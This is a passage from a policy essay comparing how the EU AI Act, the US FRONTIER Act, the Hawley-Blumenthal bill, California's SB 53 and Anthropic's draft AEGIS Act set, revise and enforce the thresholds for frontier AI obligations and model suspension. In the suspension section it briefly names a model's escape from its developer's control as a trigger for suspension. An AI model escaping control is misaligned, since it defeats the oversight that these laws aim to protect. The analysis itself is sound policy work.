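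The difference makes some sense, because the Commission has already examined a designated model individually, while the compute presumption applies without any examination. But at the pace METR measured, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple in the six months before the developer could first ask. By then, a model designated for being close to the frontier might be well behind it, though Hazel's model would be just as useful to a hacker.

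The Commission can also change the general rule through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) allows it to raise or lower the compute threshold and to add benchmarks, and Article 52 allows it to rewrite the Annex XIII criteria.

So far the Commission has made little visible use of these powers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office is using these requests to check whether developers are meeting their duties, not to decide which models belong in the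 strictest tier.

The Act's scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel first met in person on 23 November. By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced any designations. It also had not published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, so outsiders couldn't tell which developers had notified the Commission or whether any had successfully argued against designation.

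LexisNexis reports that the Commission's plans for 2026 gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. That order is unhelpful for cases like Hazel's, since a designation below the threshold depends on those criteria. Even the threshold review had produced no commitment by April, when Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had both urged an update.

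### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for rebutting its compute test or for designating a model that falls below the test's threshold. The developer calculates whether it is covered, and if it wrongly leaves itself out, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation.

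The bill's criteria fit badly with this power only to raise thresholds. The Under Secretary must choose thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of better algorithms among other things. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, and the Under Secretary could publish a finding to that effect but could not act on it.

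The 180-day delay is odd for a similar reason. Notice periods normally give people time to prepare for new duties. Here a change could only remove duties, so the delay would mostly keep developers in scope for another six months.

The one-way rule still has advantages. A university or start-up below the limit could plan for years knowing that no official could extend the law to it, and an agency that wanted more power would have to ask Congress. Officials could also raise the limit as ordinary training runs grew, and keep their staff focused on the largest developers. The rule works well if the initial limit is too low. But some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is probably already too high, and officials could not lower it.

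States could do little to fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting duties related to catastrophic risk on AI developers. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. Hazel would therefore have no duties under the federal law, and a state couldn't create new ones for it in those areas, though the state could still regulate how people use the model.

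This part of the bill may change, because Representative Trahan's reworked version would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues don't include the one-way thresholds in their list of changes.

### Leaving the definition to legislators or an agency

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which also sets its limit at 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

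A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so changing the definition would be about as hard as passing a new law. The secretary's proposal would at least put the question before Congress, with evidence from the government's own tests. The secretary could propose either raising or lowering the limit.

Congress has more reason to keep control here than under the FRONTIER Act, because the consequences of being in scope are harsher. A developer couldn't release a covered model unless it took part in a government testing programme, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force legislators to revisit the definition at least once.

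California's SB 53 takes a middle course. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions, and the legislature decides. The annual report makes it harder for legislators to forget the definitions, but they don't have to act on it.

Amodei would leave capability thresholds to a qualified agency. That should be much faster, and the agency could name the ability it is worried about instead of using a compute figure as a proxy. But unelected officials would then decide, in effect, which companies the government could stop. They would need enough technical knowledge to defend a threshold against companies that know their own models far better.

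### The federal definition of "Super Intelligence"

Congress could also move several lines at once by changing a definition that many laws share. President Trump started such a process on 29 September 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term has the same meaning as the old one in the US Code. The order, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition that reflects what today's most advanced systems can do.

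No proposed definition had become public by early December. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order doesn't say the proposal will be published, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. Around the deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. Such a rule would change what companies call their technology but not the scope of any AI law.

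A new statutory definition could matter much more. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same provision of the US Code, and its compute limit applies only to models that meet that definition. If Congress enacted the bill and later narrowed the shared definition to systems with very broad abilities, some models above 10^26 operations could drop out of scope even though the compute limit had not changed.

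### The power to stop a model

Work that is in scope is usually subject to reporting, testing and audits. The power to stop a model is far stronger, and American proposals differ on who should hold it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has three steps:

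1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must replace it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

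The timetable is tight, with only five days left to issue a final order if the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary decides on the fortieth. It is also hard on the developer. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order before the final one, so, constitutional claims aside, a company could have its main product shut down for six weeks before a judge looked at the case. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

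An order would also apply to fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The bill could reach a model below 10^26 operations only in this way. It wouldn't reach Hazel's model, which has no connection to any frontier model. An order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an unconnected rival that copied the model's answers could continue.

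Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would have a judge decide whether to suspend a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. The draft bars every other department, agency or officer from doing so. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause for restrictions on frontier models based on imminent catastrophic risk, and it binds even the president.

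Under the draft, a judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Reporters noted that this is a high bar, and that Anthropic would be writing rules for itself. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft is in line with the company's Advanced AI Framework and that its policies are "sensible".

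That reply doesn't justify setting the bar at 50 people. A better defence is that the FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures, and that suspension should be rare because it is the harshest thing a government can do to a product. Anthropic also has some experience of this kind of disruption, since American export restrictions cut off customers' access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

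The criticism still has merit, because a model likely to kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage would fall below both thresholds. Nobody can forecast the toll of a cyberattack on a hospital precisely enough to tell 40 deaths from 60. The word "imminent" may matter even more than the figures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk must be "present or impending", so a model that could already help someone build a biological weapon might qualify even if no one had started. The AEGIS draft, as The News International describes it, seems to require the harm itself to be imminent, which would be difficult to prove for a weapon that takes months to make.

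A judge is better protected from political pressure than a cabinet secretary, but has no technical staff and would depend heavily on the evidence Commerce brought. Congress could let the Secretary act at once and require a judge's approval within a few days. That way the government could still move quickly, and the developer wouldn't wait six weeks for a court.

### Predictability against adaptability

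Neither proposal would clearly help with Hazel. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers don't cover Hazel's model, and the AEGIS draft wouldn't either if it uses the compute and size limits that Anthropic proposed in June. Someone would have to bring Hazel into scope before anyone could require it to do more.

| Rule or proposal | Who could bring Hazel into scope | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Designate the model under Annex XIII |
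| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Amend the law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress | Approve a lower limit by joint resolution |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | Amend the law, perhaps after a yearly recommendation |
| Amodei's outline | Congress | Extend the law beyond frontier companies |

The American designs are more predictable than the EU's. A company that commits chips to a three-month run and its investors both know which duties will apply at the end. This predictability has some value for safety too, because a developer that can see a duty coming has time to hire testers and improve its security. Under the EU's design, Hazel could follow the published number carefully and still end up in the strictest tier.

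But the American designs adjust slowly compared with AI progress. At METR's pace, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between the FRONTIER Act's reviews. A relative threshold would adjust automatically, but it would rise with the frontier, so it wouldn't help with small models.

Using different procedures for the general threshold and for individual cases would remove much of the conflict. The threshold affects every developer's plans, so there are good reasons to change it on a known schedule and with notice. A designation affects one developer, and officials can base it on tests of a model that already exists. An unexpected designation is also a fairly small burden if it first requires the developer only to report and submit to further tests. Congress could add this designation power to the FRONTIER Act and have each designation lapse after a year unless officials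 renewed it with fresh evidence, much as final emergency orders lapse after 90 days.

The EU already has such a power, but it works only if the Commission finds out. Hazel's outside tester has no obvious duty to tell anyone. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but these are for suspected breaches of the Act, and Hazel may not have committed one. The scientific panel could raise an alert if one of its 60 experts heard about the test. Even a prompt designation would have limited effect if Hazel had let the public download the weights four months earlier, because the Commission could impose duties on Hazel but couldn't recall the copies.
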